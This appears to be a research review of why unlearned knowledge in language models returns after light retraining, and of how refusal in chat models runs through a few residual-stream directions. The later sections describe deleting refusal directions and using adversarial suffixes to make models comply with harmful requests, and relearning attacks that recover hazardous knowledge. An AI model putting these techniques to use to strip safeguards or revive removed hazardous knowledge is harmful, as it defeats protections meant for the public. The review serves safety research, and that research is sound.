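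They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on every wrong answer. They unlearned the facts as plain statements, but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5 percent. Retraining used six learning rates and ran for up to six epochs on two different splits, and they kept the best rate. The measure is the recovery rate:

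$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

Retraining also teaches a model the question format, and dividing by the original model's score after the same retraining corrects for that.

For all three methods, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for facts the model had learned in pretraining, the first phase of training on general text. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because random guessing scores 25 percent. If the original model scored 80 percent after retraining, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean the unlearned model scored about 70. Counting from 25 percent, it would have regained 45 of 55 points, or 82 percent. Deeb and Roger estimate the sampling error of the accuracies at up to 5.5 points, too little to change the conclusion.

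On the dataset of events, accuracy on the forgotten events after retraining remained high even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25 percent. Restricting the penalty to the tokens that state the year made no significant difference either.

To check whether the retraining had taught the model the missing answers, Deeb and Roger paired random names with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen them. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2 percent, not far above chance. The control covers only the birthdays, since no version of Llama lacks the events or the MMLU facts. For those pretrained facts, the case against reteaching depends on how Deeb and Roger selected the questions.

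### Why facts added by fine-tuning flatter a method

Deeb and Roger first had to fine-tune the model on the birthdays. They then unlearned and retrained as before, and this time the recovery rate was below 35 percent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU. If the original model scored 98 percent, a model that knew none of the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 32 percent, so the first two methods seem to have left almost none of that knowledge.

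Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is therefore easier to undo than pretraining. Yet researchers often test unlearning on invented facts that they have just fine-tuned into the model. The TOFU benchmark, for example, consists of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Success on such facts may not show that a method can remove a fact that appeared in thousands of training documents. These tests also depend heavily on the data. In an earlier version of the birthday experiment the facts did return, but some names had appeared twice with different birthdays, and removing the duplicates reversed the result.

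Tests on invented facts can also show that unlearning was incomplete. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B about the fictional writers in the TOFU benchmark, then unlearned some of them. They compared activations before and after unlearning to find a single direction, and shifted the unlearned models' activations back along it. This restored 50 percent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma without retraining. Finding the direction requires the model from before unlearning, so the result shows that knowledge remained in the weights, not that an outsider could extract it.

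Deeb and Roger also tested their method on a model in which they had deliberately hidden the knowledge. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the layers, with the second half frozen, until the model scored 98 percent. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second, using other birthdays as the retain set, so that the model had to stop giving some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35 percent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83. The first half had not changed, so the knowledge was still there. Since retraining recovered the hidden knowledge, the low recovery rates after gradient difference on all layers are more likely to reflect real removal.

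### What prompts and probes detect

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and most evaluations of unlearning just ask the model questions. The results depend heavily on the question format. After CRISP, Gemma-2-2B answered 2 percent of Suslik's open questions about the target concepts but 33 percent of the multiple-choice versions. Guessing explains much of that gap. If the model knew the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guessed the rest, its score would be $k + 0.25(1-k)$, which puts $k$ at about 11 percent. For RMU, the same calculation gives 25 percent, compared with 7 percent on open questions, so the model could recognize some answers that it no longer produced.

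Testing in another language can also reveal knowledge that unlearning left behind. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen about the fictitious authors in English, and the model scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the authors it was meant to forget. Unlearning with English texts lowered this score by 90 points, but unlearning with German translations of the same facts lowered it by only 17. A developer who unlearned and tested in German could easily miss that the model could still answer in English.

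Questions can also test a fact indirectly. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, applied six methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B and measured the share of the original accuracy that each removed. In Qwen3-32B, RMU removed 51 percent on direct questions but only 30 percent on questions that the model could answer by eliminating the alternatives. Unlearning can also remove more accuracy on indirect questions than on direct ones. In Llama, RMU removed 22 percent on direct questions and 88 percent on those that combine two conditions. For some methods, accuracy on certain types of question rose after unlearning. Their "recovery rate" is the share of successfully forgotten answers that an attack brings back, so it can't be compared with Deeb and Roger's.

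Zhang and colleagues tried to recover forgotten answers by changing only the prompt. They deleted each word of a question in turn and measured how much the original model's probability for its answer fell. They then asked the unlearned model the question again, adding an instruction to focus on the words that had mattered most. Averaged over six methods, this recovered 51 percent of the forgotten answers about news articles and 31 percent of those about the Harry Potter books. For RMU, the figures were only 10 and 14 percent. The method tries many combinations of words, so some recoveries will be due to luck, especially on multiple-choice questions.

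Most prompts fail to recover the knowledge that RMU targets, and at first linear probes seemed to fail too. Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations of their unlearned models with half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, so Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than mask the information. But when Deeb and Roger retrained the unlearned Zephyr model that Li's group had released, it regained most of its lost accuracy.

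The probes missed the knowledge because they read activations, while the knowledge is in the weights. After layer $\ell$, RMU has made the activations on hazardous questions nearly constant, so a probe has little to read. Before layer $\ell-2$, the network is identical to the original, so a probe that fails there would also have failed before unlearning. The weights of the later layers still hold whatever knowledge they held before unlearning, but those layers no longer receive inputs that would elicit it.

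| | Prompts | Linear probes | Retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 31% on biosecurity questions, 25% by guessing | Slightly above chance | Most of the lost accuracy returns |
| Edits guided by causal tracing, athletes' sports | New answer rarely carries over to multiple choice | Old sport readable almost perfectly in early layers | Up to 63% recovered |
| Edits to lookup layers, athletes' sports | New answer carries over best | Old sport least readable | About 20% recovered |

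Probes are more useful when they succeed. Guo and colleagues trained theirs on athletes whose sport they had not edited, so the probes could not have memorized the edited athletes' sports. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes could still read the old sport almost perfectly in early layers, even though the output had changed. For the edits to lookup layers, the evidence from probes is partly circular, unlike the relearning result. Guo and colleagues chose these layers because probes could read the sport there, and then found that probes read it less well after the edits.

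Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, likewise found that information about forgotten data remained linearly readable after unlearning that looked successful. They divide the information about forgotten data into a part that unlearning removed and a part shared by the models before and after unlearning. The larger the shared part, the more vulnerable the model was to known attacks that reconstruct the data. They suggest using the size of the shared part as a risk score, so that a system can decline to answer when the score is high.

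Retraining can also fail to reveal remaining knowledge, since some methods aim to make fine-tuning ineffective. One of them, RepNoise, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful content. When Deeb and Roger tested it, the protected model did as well as the original after the same retraining, but only once they had searched many more learning rates and training lengths. A weaker search could have made RepNoise appear to remove the knowledge, and the same caution applies to the relearning scores of PISCES and EMBER.

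Each fact might also be blocked at a different place in the network, in which case undoing the block on the facts in $T$ would not restore those in $V$. Deeb and Roger expect their test would then recover little, even though the information was still in the weights. The test is also limited to separate facts. A skill such as writing code can't easily be divided into independent pieces, because training on some programming tasks improves performance on others.

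## Why a little fine-tuning brings unlearned knowledge back

When Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, the models also recovered most of the others, so their weights must still have contained some information about those facts. Three explanations of what the weights still contained lead to different predictions.

### Spare copies, shared features and thin blocks

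Suppose that unlearning has stopped a model from giving "German" as Merkel's mother tongue.

According to the spare-copy explanation, unlearning weakens the components that normally supply the answer but leaves another set that also holds the fact, and retraining strengthens that set until it can supply the answer.

According to the shared-feature explanation, the network builds the unlearned answer from features it also uses for facts it should keep. For instance, a feature for German politicians may help the network recall facts about Merkel, Helmut Kohl and Olaf Scholz. Unlearning the facts about Merkel distorts that feature. Fine-tuning on facts about Kohl and Scholz repairs it, which also brings back the facts about Merkel.

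On the thin-block explanation, a small change blocks knowledge that is otherwise intact, and retraining that undoes the change releases everything behind it.

| | State of the weights after unlearning | Data that bring the fact back | Components that carry the recovered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copies | Original route damaged, another one intact | Data that strengthen the other route | Different ones from before |
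| Shared features | Features damaged, also for some retained facts | Data that use the same features | The original ones |
| Thin block | Almost everything unchanged | Any data that push against the block, whatever their subject | The original ones |

All three predict that the fact returns faster than a model without it could learn it, so fast recovery alone cannot decide between them.

The spare-copy explanation is also incomplete. If another set of components could produce "German" alone, the model would still answer "German" after unlearning, and training would continue to work against whatever produced that answer. Once the model stops giving the answer, any surviving copy must be either too weak to produce it alone or blocked from affecting the output. If it is blocked, removing the block brings the answer back.

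### A network small enough to read

Nobody can tell from a large model's weights which explanation is right, so *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks that learn logical formulas. A formula has several clauses, such as "$x_6$, $x_{15}$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{10}$ are all true", and the network should output yes if at least one clause is true. Some neurons in the first layer have large positive weights on the variables of a clause and push the output towards yes. Others push it towards no when the active variables do not complete any clause. Each clause stands for one piece of knowledge, and its trace is visible in the weights.

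Kodama and colleagues removed one or two clauses with gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to do even better on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the original on data without the target clause. They chose settings that stopped the network from detecting the target clause but still let it detect the others.

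They then retrained each network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when it again detected 80 percent of the inputs that satisfied the erased clause. The table gives medians for formulas whose clauses share no variables. A cosine distance of 0 means a neuron's weights point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are perpendicular to that direction.

| | Distance from the original weights (yes-neurons, no-neurons) | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the other clauses only |
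|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000, 0.002 | 7 epochs | 9 epochs | 37 epochs; 54% of runs never got there |
| Task vector | 0.004, 0.017 | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 14 epochs; 17% never got there |
| New student | 1.013, 0.989 | 17 epochs | No run got there | No run got there |

Gradient ascent had suppressed the clause while barely rotating the weights, as the thin-block explanation predicts. Training on only the other clauses then brought it back in 46 percent of runs. The median of 37 epochs must cover only those runs, because more than half of all runs never reached the threshold.

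When the clauses shared variables, training on the other clauses revived the removed one faster and more often. After gradient ascent, only 17 percent of runs failed to revive it, and the median time to revival fell to 25 epochs. After the task-vector method, every run revived it, with a median of 6 epochs. The shared-feature explanation predicts this, but the two explanations are hard to separate here because even clauses without shared variables can share neurons.

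Kodama and colleagues also asked in which direction the weights moved during retraining. For one neuron and the variables of one clause, let $d_0$ be the difference between the original and the erased weights, and $d_f$ the difference between the retrained and the erased weights. The share of the movement that lies along the path of erasure is

$$\frac{|d_f \cdot d_0|}{\|d_f\|\,\|d_0\|}$$

After training on unrelated clauses, this share was between 0.98 and 1.00 for the erased clause, whether it had been erased by gradient ascent or the task-vector method. If the weights had moved in random directions, the share would have averaged about 0.42 for clauses with four variables and 0.29 for clauses with eight, the smallest and largest sizes in the study. Kodama and colleagues conclude that retraining tends to restore the original encoding, and that random drift doesn't explain the recovery well.

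The result may depend less on a trace of the old clause than it seems. All variables of a clause play the same role, so a neuron that detects the clause gives them similar weights. Erasure lowers those weights together, and any training that makes the neuron more responsive raises them together, which also gives a share near 1. The measure also ignores sign, so weights that moved further from their original values would score just as high, though the return of the clause suggests that they moved back.

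The new student is the study's closest approximation to a network that never learned the clause. It needed 17 epochs to relearn the clause from data on that clause alone, compared with 7 after gradient ascent. Its distance of about 1 is weak evidence that the clause is absent, because two networks trained from different random weights usually put the same content in different neurons. It failed to relearn the clause from data on all clauses, but that may be because, as Kodama and colleagues suggest, its new encoding has little room for another clause. The 80 percent threshold counts only correct detections, so a network that answered yes to nearly everything would pass it.

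### Two students with the same outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made a much more exact comparison with a model that never learned the skill, using transformers. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. If Korean were perfectly removed from the first model, it should behave like the oracle.

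They then trained two students to copy the oracle's output on both English and Korean text. One student started from the weights of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. The training loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities $p$ that the two models give to each possible next token $y$:

$$\sum_y p_{\text{oracle}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(y)}{p_{\text{student}}(y)}$$

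It is zero only if the probabilities are identical, and it fell almost to zero for both students, so no test of their answers on such text could have distinguished them.

Lee and colleagues then trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from bilingual weights learned Korean quickly. The one that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. The ordering was the same at every learning rate they tried, and also in a second setting, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

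Most unlearning methods train on a model's outputs, and the most they aim for is to match the outputs of a model that never saw the data. Lee's experiments with student models show that a method could fully reach this goal and still leave the skill easy to restore. This finding is also the basis for a removal method that distils an unlearned model into a newly initialised one.

The oracle also narrows the shared-feature explanation. It has whatever features training on English alone would produce, and they did not help it learn Korean quickly. The bilingual student's head start must therefore come from something that Korean training left in its weights. This could be a spare copy, an intact route behind a block, or features that the network formed for both languages together. Lee and colleagues compared learning curves and did not examine which components the student used. Korean also made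 up half of the bilingual model's training data. Hazardous biology would make up a much smaller share of a normal model's data, so it might leave less behind.

### When forgetting becomes hard to reverse

A low score after unlearning doesn't measure how much the network has changed inside. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies forgetting as catastrophic if the network also loses knowledge it was meant to keep, and as reversible if brief retraining restores performance on the forget set. Unlearning aims for forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

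They compared the activations of the original, unlearned and retrained models layer by layer. Their measures included centred kernel alignment, which is close to 1 when two models' activations occupy nearly the same subspace, and mean PCA distance. Mean PCA distance is how far a model's activations have shifted, averaged over all layers, within the plane of the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most.

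One experiment applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B for 100 successive requests to remove arXiv abstracts and computer code, then retrained the model on all the texts it had been trained to forget.

| Learning rate | Accuracy on forgotten texts: original, unlearned, retrained | Accuracy on retained texts: original, unlearned, retrained | Mean PCA distance on forgotten texts: unlearned, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
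| 0.000003 | 78.9%, 16.8%, 80.8% | 65.5%, 14.4%, 65.2% | 9.6, 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% | 11.5, 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% | 133.2, 104.6 |

The unlearned model looked ruined at all three learning rates, but retraining restored it at the two lower ones. The PCA distance predicted this before retraining, when it was more than ten times as large in the model that never recovered as in the other two.

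Recovery on the forgotten texts is poor evidence of hidden knowledge, because the model was retrained on those same texts. Recovery on the retained texts is stronger evidence, because accuracy rose from 6.2 to 65.0 percent although the retraining data did not include them. Most of that ability must therefore have survived in the weights. An apparent return of forgotten knowledge can also be partly due to recovered general ability. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent had severely damaged Zephyr-7B, and a relearning attack raised its general accuracy from 26 to 55 percent. The paper attributes the accompanying gain on the forget set to partial repair of the collapsed model.

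Xu's group came closest to the ideal outcome with a variant of gradient difference that changes only influential weights. In one run, accuracy on forgotten texts fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent and reached only 31.5 percent after retraining. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because they had retrained on unrelated data. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on retained texts had also dropped by 14 points, a large drop for a result classed as non-catastrophic.

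Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, suggest why the reversible state is so common. They trained a small transformer on a mix of English and French text, then continued with English only. The model had stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100 steps. The model recovered French immediately if it returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less well if it returned later.

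Their explanation depends on how Adam, a common training algorithm, moves the weights. Each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however large the gradient is. If every step pushes the same way, the weight has moved about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If the pushes have random signs, they mostly cancel and the weight has moved only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Covering a distance $D$ therefore takes

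$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta} \qquad\text{or}\qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Luo and colleagues tested this with an artificial grammar from which they deleted half of the rules before fine-tuning. The time until the model stopped using the deleted rules scaled as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, as expected from steady pressure. The time until its representations of those rules decayed scaled as $1/\eta^2$, as expected from random drift. A tenfold lower learning rate thus delays the change in output by a factor of 10 and the loss of the representations by a factor of 100, which lengthens the period when the model no longer uses the rules but still represents them.

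The times may not apply to unlearning, because this fine-tuning only left out the unwanted material, whereas gradient ascent trains against it throughout. But the result shows that training can produce a thin block without any method designed to hide knowledge.

### Revival from harmless data

Training a neural network on one thing can restore its knowledge of another, even when the network is very simple. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces this observation to 1987 experiments in which training on unrelated associations restored forgotten ones. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), a language model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. The recovery is sometimes inexact. One model that had unlearned the invented book title "The Whisper of Hearts" recovered it as "The Whispering Heart".

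Harmless fine-tuning data can bring back unlearned knowledge even when they have nothing to do with it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a Harry Potter test, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler revived the forgotten answers about as well as passages about Harry Potter did. A benchmark called BLUR had found that data closer to the forgotten topic revived more, but its data sets differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. When every set was given the same number of steps and the best score during training was recorded, most of the advantage of related data disappeared.

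The researchers suspected that the form of the retraining sentences mattered more than their subject. To test this, they had Llama-2-7B unlearn ten fictitious authors from the TOFU benchmark. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given the place and date of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same wording, but of different authors. Similarity to the test questions, based on how many characters must change to turn one sentence into another, was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

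After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining the model on questions about the same authors did not bring the names back, however long it lasted. But retraining on questions in the same wording brought them back after a few steps. The same happened with two other unlearning methods.

If $g_r$ is the gradient of the loss on the retraining data and $g_f$ the gradient on the forgotten data, one small training step changes the loss on the forgotten data by approximately

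$$\Delta L_f \approx -\eta\; g_r \cdot g_f$$

Retraining therefore brings back the forgotten answers to the extent that the two gradients point the same way. Yoon and colleagues found much closer alignment for the set with the same wording.

Yoon and colleagues also found that unlearning suppressed the stock phrases in answers more than the names. In "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", for example, the loss rose more on the opening phrase, which recurs in many answers, than on the name. Retraining on questions about other authors restores the phrase, and the name then returns too. When the researchers had the model unlearn varied paraphrases of the questions instead, the loss on phrase and name rose about equally. After 50 unlearning steps with these paraphrases, retraining revived no names. *ReLearn* (2025) similarly found that gradient ascent and a related method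 left the model's strongest internal connections largely unchanged, while strengthening some that respond to particular question patterns.

This is good evidence for a thin block, since the change had mostly affected the wording the model uses to give the name. It also fits the shared-feature explanation, because forgotten and retained answers share the stock phrase. However, the model had learned these names by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's experiments suggest that such facts behave differently from those learned in pretraining. Wording also cannot explain everything Deeb and Roger found, because their models recovered facts about one MMLU category after retraining on others, and all of those questions were multiple-choice, a format the unlearning texts did not use.

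### How much of this is redundancy

None of these results requires a spare copy to explain it, and some count against one. In Kodama's networks, the weights that changed during recovery belonged to the same neurons and apparently moved back towards their old values. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers damaged a model's ability to complete a year with a later one by fine-tuning it on corrupted data, then retrained it on the original data. Within three epochs, the same attention heads and MLP layers had resumed their old roles. This is only modest evidence, because training on the original task might favour that mechanism regardless of what had survived. Zhang's group recovered some forgotten answers by changing only the prompt, so a working route to those answers already existed.

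Models may still hold spare copies, since Hochman's group found alternative routes for most facts in models of ordinary size. Small two-layer networks may have less room for them. The evidence supports only the claim that a model can recover quickly without any redundancy, so quick recovery is not evidence of redundancy.

To separate the explanations, an experiment has to control which parts of the network can contribute to recovery. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) did this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using a toy network that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, then restored a single bias (a constant added to an output) to its earlier value. They scored recovery by how often an example with the feature ranked above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Restoring the bias raised the score from 0.50 to 0.82 when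 the compressing layer had been frozen during suppression, but the score stayed at 0.50 when that layer had been free to change. Another intervention made the output larger but ranked examples without the feature higher, so a larger output alone does not prove recovery.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) shows how to find where a network keeps knowledge it seems to have lost. Speech models that had switched from one language to another relearned the lost language faster than models that had never heard it. Swapping the earliest layers between the two kinds of model removed most of this advantage, while swapping later layers removed less.

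The same approach could settle the question for facts in a language model. Researchers would use Hochman's search to find the main route to each fact, then unlearn all the facts, retrain on some and test the others. They would do the retraining twice, once with the original route disabled throughout by replacing its outputs with averages, and once with the route working but its weights frozen as unlearning left them.

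| | Original route disabled | Original route frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Spare copy elsewhere | The fact returns quickly | The fact returns quickly |
| Damaged shared features in the route | No quick return | No quick return |
| Block after the route | No quick return | The fact returns quickly |

Relearning counts as quick only if it is faster than in a model that never learned the facts and received the same treatment. This comparison is needed because even a model retrained without the forgotten facts can recover some of them after further training, as *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) showed on graphs of linked facts. The comparison cannot distinguish damaged features from a block inside the route, which RMU could create. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary how many features the retraining data share with the forgotten facts while keeping the wording the same. They would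 also need to report results for each fact separately, because a network may hold spare copies of some facts but not others.

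## Refusal, a behaviour that passes through few directions

Chat models refuse some requests, such as one for help with a burglary. Developers train this behaviour after the model has learned to predict text, by fine-tuning it on examples of good replies or on people's preferences between replies. Like factual recall, refusal depends on many components, but one small change often turns it off. Much of what these components contribute to refusal seems to lie along a single direction in the residual stream.

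### One vector from two averages

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the fixed tokens that a chat template inserts between the user's instruction and the model's reply. If $H$ and $S$ are the harmful and harmless sets and $h(p)$ is the stream vector for prompt $p$ at one layer and position, the difference between the two averages is

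$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} h(p) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} h(p)$$

Averaging cancels most of what varies within each set, such as the topic, and keeps what separates the sets. Every layer and position gives a slightly different vector. For each model, Arditi and colleagues kept the vector that most affected refusal on a small validation set and least affected everything else. They describe the result as proof that such a direction exists, and say that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

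The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Deleting the direction made them refuse far less often, and a separate classifier rated many of their replies unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". So refusal depends on the direction, and adding the direction is enough to cause it.

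A second test used 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table shows how often a classifier judged that the model had carried out the request, with and without the default system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation).

| | Unmodified | Direction deleted, default system prompt | Direction deleted, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
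| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and when it was used, deleting the direction had little effect on the two larger models. At least in that family, written instructions seem to cause refusals that do not depend on this direction. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the prompt's wording does not fully explain this and that the two families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

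The deletion barely affected other abilities. The largest model of each family stayed within 1.5 points of its original score on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which chat models often decline to answer.

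To find which components write to the refusal direction $r$, they measured how much each attention head and MLP layer in Qwen 1.8B contributes along it, then examined the eight heads that contribute most. If many heads write along $r$, as in the earlier ten-head example, deleting $r$ removes all their contributions along it, whereas deleting a few heads leaves the other heads' contributions in place.

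Some prompts interfere with refusal at the same point. An adversarial suffix is a string of apparently meaningless text that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. When Arditi and colleagues added one to harmful requests, the eight heads attended to the suffix instead of the request and wrote much less along $r$. The residual stream at the last token then resembled that of a harmless request. They tested only one suffix in one small model.

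### Cones of directions

Other directions can also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained a vector to have the desired effects instead of averaging activations. Adding more of it had to make refusal more likely, and deleting it had to stop refusal without changing replies to harmless requests. The drop in TruthfulQA accuracy was 40 percent smaller, on average, when they deleted these vectors than when they deleted the difference between average activations. Part of the loss that Arditi's group saw may therefore come from unrelated content in that difference.

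In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found up to five perpendicular directions $b_i$ such that mixtures of them also control refusal:

$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The mixtures form a cone, which for two directions is the quarter of a plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random directions from each cone and found more directions with weak effects in cones with more dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams are wider.

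Five perpendicular directions may not correspond to five separate mechanisms, because later layers can combine them. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one of two perpendicular refusal directions, activations in later layers also became less aligned with the other. They therefore used a stricter test, in which two directions count as independent only if deleting either one does not change the activations' alignment with the other at any layer examined.

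Several directions passed this test, and their effects added up. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more of them together reduced refusal further than deleting the averaged direction did. Deleting several averaged directions from different layers did not reduce refusal further, which suggests that they were versions of the same direction.

Like Hochman's search for alternative paths to a fact, this search can find something that the network could use but normally doesn't. To address this weakness, Wollschläger and colleagues trained suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions through the prompt alone. The suffixes suppressed it, and the model then complied with 36 percent of the harmful requests, about as many as after deleting the direction. A prompt can therefore act on this direction, though the suffixes may have changed other things too. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained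 all their vectors towards the same target replies, which they say may have hidden more distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

A chat model may decline a request because it is harmful, but also because the question is incomplete, nobody can know the answer, or the question assumes the model has a body, such as asking whether it has ever hit anyone. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six kinds involve harmful or sensitive content, four involve questions that the model cannot properly answer, and one comes from a test of needless refusals.

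They compared the 11 directions in Gemma by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They describe values of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, and the median of the 55 pairs is 0.57. At that value, about a third of each vector's squared length lies along the other. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes are nearly the same (0.92), while those for incomplete questions and needless refusals are almost perpendicular (−0.06). Directions computed from different samples of the same kind of prompt had similarities of 0.95 or more, so the differences between kinds are not due to the choice of prompts. The similarities may be somewhat too high, because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting an average over the same pool of harmless requests.

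Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. At the strength chosen for Gemma, the model refused 92 to 100 percent of the requests it should decline and 93 to 100 percent of those it should answer. The other two models gave similar results, except that the direction for incomplete questions worked less well. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control. However, differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything. At three tenths of that strength, the directions for the four kinds of unanswerable question made Gemma refuse 38 to 40 percent of the requests it should answer, compared with 56 to 82 percent for the other seven.

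The direction also affected the wording of the refusal. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete questions replied that it could not understand. When steered along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, it replied that it is an AI and cannot act in the world. The pattern was clear in Gemma but much weaker in the other two models, where the "person" direction mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

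Deleting a direction separated the kinds of request more clearly. Joad and colleagues removed one direction derived from safety refusals and counted how many requests of each kind the models still refused. They used 47 requests per kind, all of which the unmodified Gemma had refused.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of harmful or sensitive content | 0–11% | 2–15% | 0–11% |
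| Further harmful requests, from a test of when to decline | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete questions | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Questions without a knowable answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Tasks beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |

More than half of Gemma's refusals disappeared even for questions unrelated to harm, so the safety direction contributes to every kind of refusal. But the remaining 34 to 45 percent must depend on something else. The figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret, because nobody checked whether those models had refused all of these requests to begin with.

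Deletion also depends much more than addition on finding the right direction. On a common set of refused requests, deleting any one of the 11 directions turned at most 14 percent of Gemma's refusals into answers, although adding any of them made the model refuse nearly everything. We would expect this if the network reads refusal along one direction and the engineer has found another with a cosine of 0.7 to it. Adding enough of the wrong direction still pushes the signal over any threshold, but deleting it leaves 51 percent of the signal. The 14 percent is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table unless the safety direction used there differed from all 11.

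Joad and colleagues also report that a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppresses refusal broadly. They summarize the effect as removing 70 to 87 percent of refusals, depending on the model, but their detailed results support a weaker claim. Directions from equal mixtures removed 46 percent or less on average, and the higher figures match other selections of prompts. In Gemma, even the best direction left 59 percent of the refusals of unanswerable questions in place. Much of refusal is common to all kinds, but no single direction they found accounts for all of it.

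Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which PISCES also uses to split activations into features, to look for what the directions have in common. For each kind of request, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on answered ones. Adding the average direction of the top ten features caused refusal, while random features had a much weaker effect. Any two kinds of request shared 731 to 977 of their top 1,000 features. They describe a shared core of features plus a longer tail specific to certain topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers.

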